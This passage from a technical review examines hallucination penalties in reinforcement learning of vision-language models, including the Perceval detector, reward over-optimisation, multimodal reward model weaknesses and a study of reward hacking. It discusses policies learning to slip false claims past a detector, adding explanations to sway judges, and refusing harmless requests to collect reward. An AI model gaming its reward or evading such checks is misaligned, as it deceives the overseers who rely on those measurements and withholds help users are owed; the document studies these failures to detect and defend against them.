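The penalty has more effect on false details that have no bearing on the question. If the spoon appears equally often in right and wrong answers, plain GRPO gives it an average advantage of zero, so training does not discourage it. With Perceval the average is (0.9 − 1.1)/2 = −0.1, which discourages it slightly but steadily. But a correlation with right answers easily outweighs this effect. If a share $q$ of the spoon's appearances are in right answers, the average is $0.9q - 1.1(1-q) = 2q - 1.1$, which is negative only when $q$ is below 55%, compared with 50% under plain GRPO. False phrases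 that usually accompany right answers become more common with either method.

The penalty also shrinks as the policy improves. If a share $p$ of the group's answers is right, an irrelevant false detail has an average advantage of $-2\alpha\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This average is −0.1 when half the answers are right, −0.06 when nine in ten are, and zero when they all are. Perceval therefore has no effect on questions that the policy always gets right, however much of the reasoning is false.

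### Results against plain GRPO

Min and colleagues trained each policy on a mix of visual search and more general reasoning questions. They applied the penalty only to the questions about perception and used plain GRPO for the rest, including the mathematics. The comparison policies had plain GRPO throughout. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Test | 3B, plain GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, plain GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
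|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*: small objects in large images | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK: basic visual skills, such as relative depth | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MMStar: questions that need the image | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite: practical scenes | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA: photographs, many from vehicles | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision: competition problems with figures | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
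| MathVista: mathematics with diagrams and plots | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA: reading charts | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Perceval improved scores in 14 of the 16 comparisons, with small losses on BLINK for the 3B policy and on ChartQA for the 7B policy. A single policy's scores on different tests are not independent, but chance would rarely produce such consistent gains.

The individual gains are less certain. V* has only 191 images, so the rise from 80.1% to 83.3% is six more correct answers, and the rise from 84.3% to 86.4% is four. Plain GRPO had already produced most of the 3B policy's improvement from 60.7%. The gain on ChartQA is also unclear, because the 3B policy scores 86.5% in the main results but 85.0% in a comparison of penalty strengths, apparently with the same settings.

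Min and colleagues say that the largest improvements on V* came from questions about position, particularly for the 3B policy, but the figures they cite, 86.95% and 90.43%, are for questions about attributes. On position, the 3B policy rose from 69.7% to 72.4%, a gain of two right answers. The 7B policy fits their account better, since three of its four additional right answers were about position.

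The gains in mathematics are surprising because Perceval never checked the mathematical training questions. Min and colleagues attribute them to better perception, since a model has to read a chart or a figure before it can reason about it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One possible test would be to give the policies the same problems with the figures described in words.

### When a stronger penalty did worse

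Min and colleagues tried three penalty strengths on the 3B policy:

| Penalty strength | V* | RealWorldQA | MathVision | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 80.1 | 62.2 | 23.4 | 83.3 |
| 0.03 | 81.7 | 63.1 | 22.7 | 84.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 26.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 22.0 | 84.6 |

At 0.3, the policy did worse than with no penalty on three of the four tests. Their explanation is that Perceval flags whole phrases, so the penalty also falls on harmless words such as articles and prepositions. The bicycle example fits this explanation. There, Perceval flagged a 17-word sentence because of the surfboard, though most of those words would be fine in another sentence. A detector that marks single tokens, as TLDR does, would penalise fewer harmless words.

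False alarms could have the same effect, because a stronger penalty also penalises true phrases more when Perceval flags them by mistake. Using phrases marked by people instead of Perceval's lists, at the same penalty strength, would show which explanation matters more. If the problem is penalising whole phrases, the loss at 0.3 would remain. The loss on V* is only three questions, so part of it may be noise.

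Min and colleagues chose 0.1 from three settings using some of the tests in their main results. The best of three settings will usually look a little better than it really is, so the 3B gains are probably somewhat inflated.

### Cutting the answer and trying again

Perceval can also correct answers after training. When it flags a phrase, the system deletes the answer from that phrase onward and has the policy continue from the remaining text. This repeats until Perceval finds no more errors or the number of tries runs out. In the living room example, the policy would start again from "A" and might now write "blue cup". Deleting everything after the first error makes sense if one false statement leads to others, as the SENTINEL experiments suggested.

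A second version adds a hint after the cut, telling the policy to reconsider and what Perceval objected to. The comparison is with majority voting, in which the policy answers several times and the most common answer wins. These are the 3B policy's scores on V*:

| Tries | Majority voting | Cut and regenerate | Cut, hint and regenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| 8 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
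| 16 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.5 |

With 16 tries, cutting and regenerating got 171 questions right, seven more than majority voting. Voting stopped improving after eight tries, presumably because it can't help when the policy makes the same mistake most of the time. On BLINK, the advantage was about one percentage point (49.5% against 48.4%).

Telling the policy what was wrong didn't help, and Min and colleagues suspect it had seen too few examples of such self-correction in training. The differences were only two questions, so the two versions may be equally good.

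The methods had the same number of tries but used different amounts of computation. Voting needs 16 complete answers. Cutting reuses the start of each answer and often stops early, but Perceval must write a full check every time. Voting also did not use a detector. Letting Perceval choose among 16 complete answers would have shown whether the benefit comes from cutting or from having a second model check the work.

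### The levelling-off argument

Min and colleagues give two reasons to think reward hacking did not happen. The first is that Perceval only adjusts the advantage of particular tokens, which they consider harder to exploit than a score for the whole answer.

At a penalty strength of 0.1, evading Perceval changes a token's advantage by at most a tenth, whereas the correctness of the final answer determines whether the advantage is positive. A policy that wrote empty text to avoid being flagged would therefore lose far more than it gained if its answers got worse.

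But this protection comes from the final-answer reward and the weak penalty, not from scoring small pieces of text. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small text-only model against a reward model that scores each step of a solution. With no reward for the final answer, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps and stayed there while accuracy fell to zero. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies trained on step-level rewards learned to write empty or nonsensical answers. After the reward model was changed, they put the whole solution into one long step instead.

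The second reason is that the share of answers Perceval flagged fell at first during training and then levelled off. Min and colleagues argue that the share would have kept falling if the policy had been learning to deceive Perceval, so they take the levelling-off as confirmation that the improvement is real.

The trouble is that Perceval, the detector under suspicion, supplies the measurement. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers contain a false statement at the start of training, and that Perceval catches 70 of them. Leaving false alarms aside, these two outcomes produce the same graph:

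| Per 1,000 answers | Flagged by Perceval | False but not flagged | All with a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| After training, if the policy became more truthful | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| After training, if the policy learned to evade Perceval | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The shape of the curve also doesn't show whether the policy has become more truthful or has learned to get false phrases past Perceval. A policy that has replaced the phrases Perceval catches with false ones it accepts has little left to gain, so its flagged share levels off, as a truthful policy's would. The flagged share may also stop falling because the penalty shrinks as more of the answers in each group are right. A continuing fall wouldn't prove deception, since a policy that kept getting more truthful would also produce one.

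The policy could also have lowered the share by making fewer claims about the image. Min and colleagues don't report how the length of the reasoning or the number of visual claims changed. In their one side-by-side example, the policy trained with Perceval describes more of the scene than the one trained with plain GRPO, which is slight evidence against this possibility.

The experiment with cutting and regenerating is better evidence that the policy didn't learn to evade Perceval completely. The procedure changes an answer only if Perceval flags something in it. The trained 3B policy got 32 of the 191 V* questions wrong with a single answer and 20 wrong after up to 16 tries. If the first attempts were about as accurate as the single answers, Perceval must have flagged at least 12 of the 32 wrong answers. So it could still find errors worth correcting after the policy had trained against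 it. But these results don't measure the false statements that Perceval didn't flag, or those in answers that were already right.

### Right answers with false reasoning

Accuracy is measured by comparing final answers with known ones, without using Perceval, so the gains are good evidence that the method improved something. But they don't show that it reduced hallucination, because models like these often give right answers alongside false descriptions.

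Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, measured this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that Min and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on worked examples and then plain GRPO raised its accuracy on seven spatial reasoning tests by one point, to 65.2%. But 26.1% of its answers contradicted the reasoning before them, and a vision-language judge rated more than a quarter of the reasoning's claims about the image as wrong. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tracked the same base model during GRPO training and found that its answers agreed less and less with its reasoning as its accuracy rose.

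Accuracy can rise even when the training images contain no useful information. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced all the training images with blank ones, and GRPO still improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results on geometry problems when tested with normal images. Geometry problems give some of the necessary information in the text, so this probably applies less to V*, where the answer is a detail of the photograph.

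However, a right answer on V* is also weak evidence that the reasoning before it relied on the right part of the image. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied two models that zoom in on parts of the image while they reason. When the researchers replaced the enlarged regions with wrong ones, accuracy on V* barely changed. The models still had the full image, so they may have found the answer there.

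The most direct evidence comes from a method much like cutting and regenerating. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had a detector check a 7B model's reasoning and made the model rewrite false statements about the image. A separate judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, measured the share of such statements that were still false. The results on MMVP, a test of perception, depended on the detector:

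| Detector | False statements about the image | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |

Both detectors removed most of the false statements, but accuracy fell with one and rose with the other. We therefore can't infer from a change in accuracy whether the text contains fewer false statements.

Kancheti and colleagues then rewarded truthful reasoning directly. They calculated a separate advantage from the share of each answer's visual claims that a judge accepted, and added it to the advantage for the final answer. This still has an effect when every answer in the group is right, whereas Perceval's penalty vanishes. The share of answers that contradicted their reasoning fell to 1.7%, the judged truth of the visual claims improved by 13%, and accuracy was higher than with plain GRPO. But they trained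 on the same signals they used to measure consistency and truth, so those two improvements also need an independent check.

### A test that would settle it

Min and colleagues could settle the question by having people judge the reasoning. The raters would see answers about new images from the original model, the policy trained with plain GRPO, and several saved copies of the policy trained with Perceval. Without knowing which model wrote each answer, they would mark every claim about the image as true or false, whether or not the final answer was right. Perceval would then check the same answers.

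The number of false claims Perceval misses helps show whether the policy became more truthful or learned to evade detection. If it became more truthful, the total number of false claims falls and the number missed doesn't increase. If it learned to evade Perceval, the number missed increases as the flagged claims disappear. The share of false claims that Perceval misses would be misleading because it rises in both cases. In the example above, it rises from 30% to 50% even when the policy improves, because the errors that are easy to catch disappear first. Counting the true claims as well would reveal whether the policy had merely become vague.

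A model could do some of the judging if people check it first. Uppaal and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 300 samples, and its verdicts on truthfulness correlated with theirs at 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a poor choice because Perceval learned from its labels and may have inherited its errors. Human raters can also disagree with each other. In *SpatialChain* (2026), their agreement on the faithfulness of whole chains of reasoning was only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Judging one claim at a time should be easier, but each answer would still need more than one rater.

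If 27% of claims are false after plain GRPO, as Kancheti and colleagues found, and 20% are false after training with Perceval, the test would need only about 570 claims from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three claims per answer, that is roughly 190 answers per policy, or somewhat more because errors in the same answer tend to occur together.

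## How optimisation magnifies a detector's errors

A detector's accuracy depends on which errors it has to catch, and training can change those errors. Suppose 600 of a policy's 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, and the detector passes 95% of the clean answers and 20% of the hallucinated ones. If a developer shows users only the answers that pass, the share with a hallucination falls from 60% to 24%.

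Now the developer trains the policy to pass the detector. The policy hallucinates as often as before, but its errors shift to kinds that the detector passes 80% of the time, perhaps from invented objects to wrong positions:

| Per 1,000 answers | Clean, passed | Hallucinated, passed | Pass rate | Detector's accuracy | Hallucinated share of passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 380 | 120 | 50% | 86% | 24% |
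| After training | 380 | 480 | 86% | 50% | 56% |

The pass rate rises from 50% to 86%, although 60% of the answers still contain a hallucination. The detector's weights have not changed, but it is now no more accurate than a coin flip. Testing it on answers the model gave before training would not reveal the problem.

The reward encourages this shift. Correcting an error that the detector usually catches raises the chance of passing from 20% to 95%. Replacing that error with one the detector usually misses raises the chance from 20% to 80%, which is four-fifths of the increase from correcting it.

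### Selection pressure in best-of-n

Best-of-n selection favours errors that the detector misses, although it can't train new errors into the policy. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a false phrase that the detector scores above everything else. Selection then returns such an answer 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 6.2% with 64, and 63% with 1,000.

The usual measure of this pressure is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For ordinary answers, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower. If there are no ties, the divergence is

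$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 3.2 for 64, the two numbers Gunjal and colleagues used. It grows slowly as candidates are added, reaching 5.9 nats at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000.

Reward-guided decoding optimises for the reward again at every sentence. Choosing each of five sentences from 30 candidates produces a total divergence of about 12 nats, more than choosing the best of 60,000 complete captions. This comparison is rough because equal divergences from different methods don't necessarily cause equal harm.

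### Over-optimisation in text models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully what happens as optimisation pressure increases. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised text-only policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation.

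The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score's change from its starting value followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, and a third of the gain is gone by 60,000. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted a later one with up to 60,000.

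Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is noise in the score. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of any increase in the score is noise. This makes the gain smaller than it looks, but under simple assumptions it can't make the answers worse. The second is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, the model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are very long. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the second cause, which also applies to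 the filtering example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. So HSA-DPO and SENTINEL may still over-optimise, even though their fixed training pairs prevent a policy from searching for a detector's weaknesses.

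Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once the divergence $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Raising this limit by one nat therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the peak gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence that the gain grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for the square-root form.

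The theory doesn't give a developer a specific limit, because the limit also depends on how much we can learn about other prompts from comparisons for one prompt. All three studies used text, with models as their gold standards. Vision-language policies probably follow curves of a similar shape, but we can't tell from these studies where the peaks are.

### How reliable multimodal reward models are

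*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models as judges on 1,250 pairs of answers, 749 of them about hallucination. Most pairs, including all those about hallucination, were ones that four small models had consistently misjudged, and people then checked the labels. The scores are therefore much lower than they would be on typical pairs; Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled ones.

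*Learning What Matters* (2026) lists results for newer reward models. The highest recent score comes from Proxy-GRM, a 7-billion-parameter model that Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rationale Matters*. Proxy-GRM writes its own criteria before comparing two answers. R1-Reward, one of the models they compare it with, also reasons in text before judging.

| Reward model or judge | Hallucination pairs judged correctly |
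|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.5% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8% |
| R1-Reward | 85.7% |
| Proxy-GRM | 93.1% |

Qwen2-VL-7B is far below 50% because it was one of the four small models used to pick the pairs. Proxy-GRM's 93.1% may overstate its accuracy, because the hallucination pairs come from three public datasets, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and its training data draws on the last two. Even if no pair appears in both training and testing, the model was trained on the same styles of error.

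*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs in six areas, including reasoning, safety and questions about images. The best models scored 72% when it appeared, and Proxy-GRM reached 85.6% a year later. The benchmark has no separate category for hallucination, so these scores don't show how well a model detects hallucinations.

Whether a high benchmark score predicts a useful reward model depends on the task. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges choose among eight answers to exam-style questions with images, and the gains correlated with the judges' VL-RewardBench scores at above 0.9. This relationship did not hold for captions in experiments by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026). *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes their reward models, which were single linear layers that took the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL, an open model, as input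 and were trained to score captions from the web above altered copies.

Two of these models, trained on different kinds of alteration, both scored about 60% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. When models that judged about 76% of those pairs correctly were used to choose among 16 captions, the chosen captions mentioned false objects about as often as ordinary ones did. Always choosing the best caption would have lowered CHAIR-s to between 6% and 9%.

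### Judging the text without the image

A reward model can do well on familiar data while largely ignoring the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on held-out pairs from the same dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Mañas and colleagues saw a similar drop on new data.

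Reward models trained and tested without images were only 1.2 points less accurate on familiar data than those with images. The most extreme case was POVID, where the errors are planted. Reward models scored 100% on its pairs with the images and 99.5% without them, so the text alone was enough to identify the false answer. One reason is that the planted errors often add details the question didn't ask about, and the models learned to mark down such details. Matching the lengths of the two answers barely reduced the accuracy of the text-only models, so length can't be the whole explanation.

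Such a shortcut could make a policy's descriptions worse. If the reward model penalises incidental details, it will penalise the potted plant in the living room as well as the spoon, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to leave out both. POVID was also a large part of the training data for reward-guided decoding, although the captions improved in that case.

To see how much the shortcuts matter on new data, Li, Wen and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model got the pair right. The ordinary reward models, which also received the image, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be harder, but a gap this large suggests heavy reliance on the text. To reduce this reliance, the researchers trained a text-only model alongside the one that receives images and gave more weight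 to pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

Differences in style can be just as misleading. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to the policy's own, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. In every best-of-n test, it also chose captions with more hallucination. It had presumably learned to recognise human writing, a skill that is little help in judging which of the policy's captions is true.

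A policy can also influence a judge by adding an explanation to its answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 vision-language models judge the same answers with and without a plausible justification. On questions prone to hallucination, the judges rejected 50.9% of wrong answers without a justification and 30.0% with one. Overall, the justifications did not make Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to accept wrong answers.

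Across all questions, the judges accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, and their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. This does little harm when every candidate comes with an explanation. But in reinforcement learning, a policy could raise its reward by learning to add explanations, whether or not its answers became more accurate.

### RoVRM and MM-RLHF

Good preference data about images is scarce, so two projects tried to build more robust reward models by supplementing it. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model first on text-only preferences, which are plentiful, then on pairs in which a caption replaced the image, and finally on about 83,000 pairs with real images. For the first two stages, they selected the examples that seemed most useful for the next stage.

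They used RoVRM both to choose among eight answers and to train LLaVA-1.5 with reinforcement learning. The comparison is with an ordinary visual reward model. These are the results on AMBER:

| Use of the reward model | 7B: answers with a false object | 7B: recall | 13B: answers with a false object | 13B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 50.3% | 37.2% | 50.6% |
| Best of 8, ordinary | 29.0% | 50.8% | 26.6% | 51.4% |
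| Best of 8, RoVRM | 23.9% | 53.2% | 22.8% | 53.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary | 29.1% | 49.1% | 23.2% | 41.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, RoVRM | 23.4% | 48.2% | 19.5% | 47.7% |

RoVRM reduced hallucination more than the ordinary reward model in every comparison. Using the reward models to choose among eight answers, a divergence of only 1.2 nats, raised recall slightly, but reinforcement learning with the same models lowered it. In the worst case, the 13B policy mentioned almost a fifth fewer of the real objects than before. We would expect this if the reward models undervalued completeness and stronger optimisation exposed the weakness. RoVRM limited the loss of recall for the 13B policy but not for the 7B one.

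*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used new human judgements instead. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers and explaining their reasons, which produced over 120,000 comparisons. The reward model learned to write a critique of an answer, then score the answer with the critique as input. In principle, this lets a developer see why an answer scored badly.

The critiques improved the reward model's rankings. Without them, it put all the answers to a prompt in the right order about 50% of the time. Training on the annotators' reasons added five points. These reasons were brief, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them, which brought the total improvement to 17%. The test had only 170 pairs, all from their own dataset.

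The improvement apparently did not extend to difficult hallucinations, since the reward model scored 50.5% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. The policy's results were also mixed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the human comparisons with a form of DPO, using the reward model to give clear-cut pairs more weight. The policy's average rating on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of its answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%, a pattern LLaVA-RLHF had also shown. On Object HalBench, the share of the policy's answers with a false object fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%. Because the policy learned mainly from the human comparisons, these results don't isolate the effect of the reward model.

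### Defences and what they assume

Relying on a KL penalty means assuming that the detector is reliable near the starting policy and that the developer knows how far the policy can safely move. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The developer still has to find the right stopping point, and can't find it from the detector's own score.

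Fresh labels on the trained policy's answers let the detector learn the errors the policy makes now. If training covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gain of $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Relabelling does not reduce ordinary noise in the score. The new labels must also be more accurate than the detector, which gets harder as the remaining errors become subtler.

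To test fresh labels for best-of-n selection, Li, Fan and colleagues retrained their reward model on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, labelled by automatic checks. The captions it chose scored 5.1 points lower on CHAIR-s than those from ordinary decoding, whereas the versions trained on altered captions had brought no improvement. Yet its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the version of the same size trained on altered captions, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would have picked the less useful model. However, both the caption labels and the final measure came from CHAIR, so the result covers only the objects that CHAIR counts.

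Using several detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. In the filtering example, a second detector with the same error rates would cut the hallucinated share of passed answers from 24% to 6% if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but would change nothing if it passed exactly the same answers. Two detectors that share a base model or training data are likely to fall in between, and optimisation pushes the policy towards the errors that both miss. SENTINEL's two object detectors worked better together than alone, but neither checked colours. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper on text models, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

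A recall reward counters the model's incentive to describe less of the image, which RoVRM's results show is a real risk. It depends on an accurate list of the objects in the image and a good balance between the two rewards. In reward-guided decoding, the best balance differed between COCO and AMBER. A recall reward based on objects also doesn't reward the model for describing colours or positions.

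The last defence is to search for the detector's mistakes before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, call their version REFORM. To find bad answers with high scores, they train a second policy on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, they take its most probable next tokens and choose

$$\arg\max_{y_t}\;\big[\,r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big]$$

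where $\pi^{-}$ is the reversed policy and $\alpha$ here sets how much fluency counts. The result should be a bad answer that the reward model likes. If it scores higher than the known good answer, the two become a new training pair with the good answer preferred. A mirror-image search looks for good answers with low scores.

For the living room image, a policy trained to hallucinate might suggest "spoon", "fork" and "notebook" as the next word, and the search would keep whichever the detector scored highest. If the detector scored the finished caption higher than the true one, it would then train on that mistake.

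Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two text-only datasets about helpfulness and safety. On average, the retrained reward models held up better when harmful answers were padded, misspelled or repetitive, and they remained about as accurate on normal answers. The method assumes that each policy reliably writes the kind of answer it is supposed to, which is a strong assumption for image descriptions. There would be little need for a detector if a policy could be trusted to write only true captions, and a policy trained to hallucinate will sometimes mention an object that is really in the image. Someone would therefore have to check the new pairs against the images. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest human labels for a similar purpose, and the search would at least focus that work on the answers that the detector is most likely to have misjudged.

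## Experiments on models that satisfy the reward without describing the image faithfully

Most of the careful measurements of over-optimisation come from text-only models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in vision-language models. They trained policies on rewards with known weaknesses and had a much larger model judge the answers. Answers got slightly worse at every model size when the reward included a keyword check for visible objects, but slightly better when a vision-language model did the checking. They conclude that whether such a reward helps depends on how reliable the checker is. This is plausible, but the two results come from different tasks, and in the second the same model was both checker and judge.

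### Three rewards of increasing detail

In the main task, the policy, a Qwen3-VL model with 2, 4, 8 or 32 billion parameters, had to decide whether to answer or refuse a request about an image. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 2,400 examples, then trained them with GRPO on 649 requests that were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. They tested the models on another 320 requests, of which 239 were harmless. A second version of the experiment added ambiguous requests.

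The simplest reward looks only for phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the request's risk label:

| Request | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Dangerous | +3 | −3 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

The policy isn't given the label. If it assigns probability $q$ to a clear-cut request being dangerous, refusing has an expected reward of $3q - 1.5(1-q)$, and answering has the negative of that. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above one third. Yao and colleagues built in this bias toward refusal deliberately.

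The second reward gives less weight to refusals and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer:

$$k = 3\sqrt{\text{share of the reference's words that appear in the answer}}$$

An answer with a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points. A refusal of a harmless request shares few words with a helpful reference, so the model now has much less incentive to refuse.

The third reward adds a check for visual evidence. Before training, a large model had listed what was visible in each image, with about 19 entries on average. The reward compares the answer's words with this list:

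$$R_3 = R_2 + 0.75\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} - 1.6\,u$$

$R_2$ is the second reward, $n$ is the number of entries on the list, and $m$ is the number of those entries that the answer mentions. The penalty depends on $u$, the share of the answer's content words that appear neither on the list nor in the reference. For refusals of dangerous requests, both new terms are multiplied by 0.3. All three rewards also subtract 0.01 points per word.

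### Two measures of reward hacking

The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, received the image, the request, the risk label, the reference and the policy's answer. It was instructed to label an answer as hacking if it was generic or irrelevant, refused unnecessarily, gave a stock refusal, or was meant to look safe rather than do the task. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of answers with that label.

By itself, this rate doesn't show what reinforcement learning did, because the policy may have given the same bad answers before. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR), which covers only the requests where training raised the reward:

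$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}) \qquad \text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big)$$

Suppose the trained policy answers 100 requests and the judge labels 30 of the answers as hacking. Training raised the reward on 50 of the requests, and 20 of the 30 hacking answers are among them. The RHR is 30% (30 of 100) and the NRFR is 40% (20 of 50). Hacking is therefore more common among the answers whose reward rose than among all the answers, while a developer who saw only the rising reward would have expected it to be less common.

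The NRFR was higher than the RHR in several settings. Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that reinforcement learning created new failures, but that doesn't quite follow, because the NRFR doesn't take into account whether the earlier answer was also a failure. If the policy refused a harmless request both before and after training, and the second refusal scored higher, that refusal counts as newly rewarded.

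The judge also rated the answers from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10, which gives better evidence because it compares them directly. With the simplest reward, the average rating fell by 0.98 points for the 2B policy and by 0.64 for the 32B policy, so training did make the answers worse. With the second reward, the average rose for every policy size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points.

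Even then, 26.4% of the 32B policy's answers had a lower rating than before. Yao and colleagues present this as harm that a good average doesn't show, but they count any drop, however small. Equally good answers often get slightly different ratings, so some of that 26.4% is probably noise.

### What the keyword check did

These are the hacking rates on the clear-cut requests:

| Policy | Refusals only | With reference words | With reference words and visual evidence |
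|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked the reward less often, and the reference words reduced hacking at every size. Adding the check for visual evidence then increased it at every size, although the check gave the reward more information about the image.

Each rise is small, about seven to eleven answers out of 320. The average over the four sizes is 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 if we treat all the answers as independent. The test with ambiguous requests gives somewhat stronger evidence, since the 2B policy's rate rose there from 30.6% to 36.7%, or by about 31 answers out of 512. The keyword check probably did some harm, and it clearly didn't bring the improvement one might have expected.

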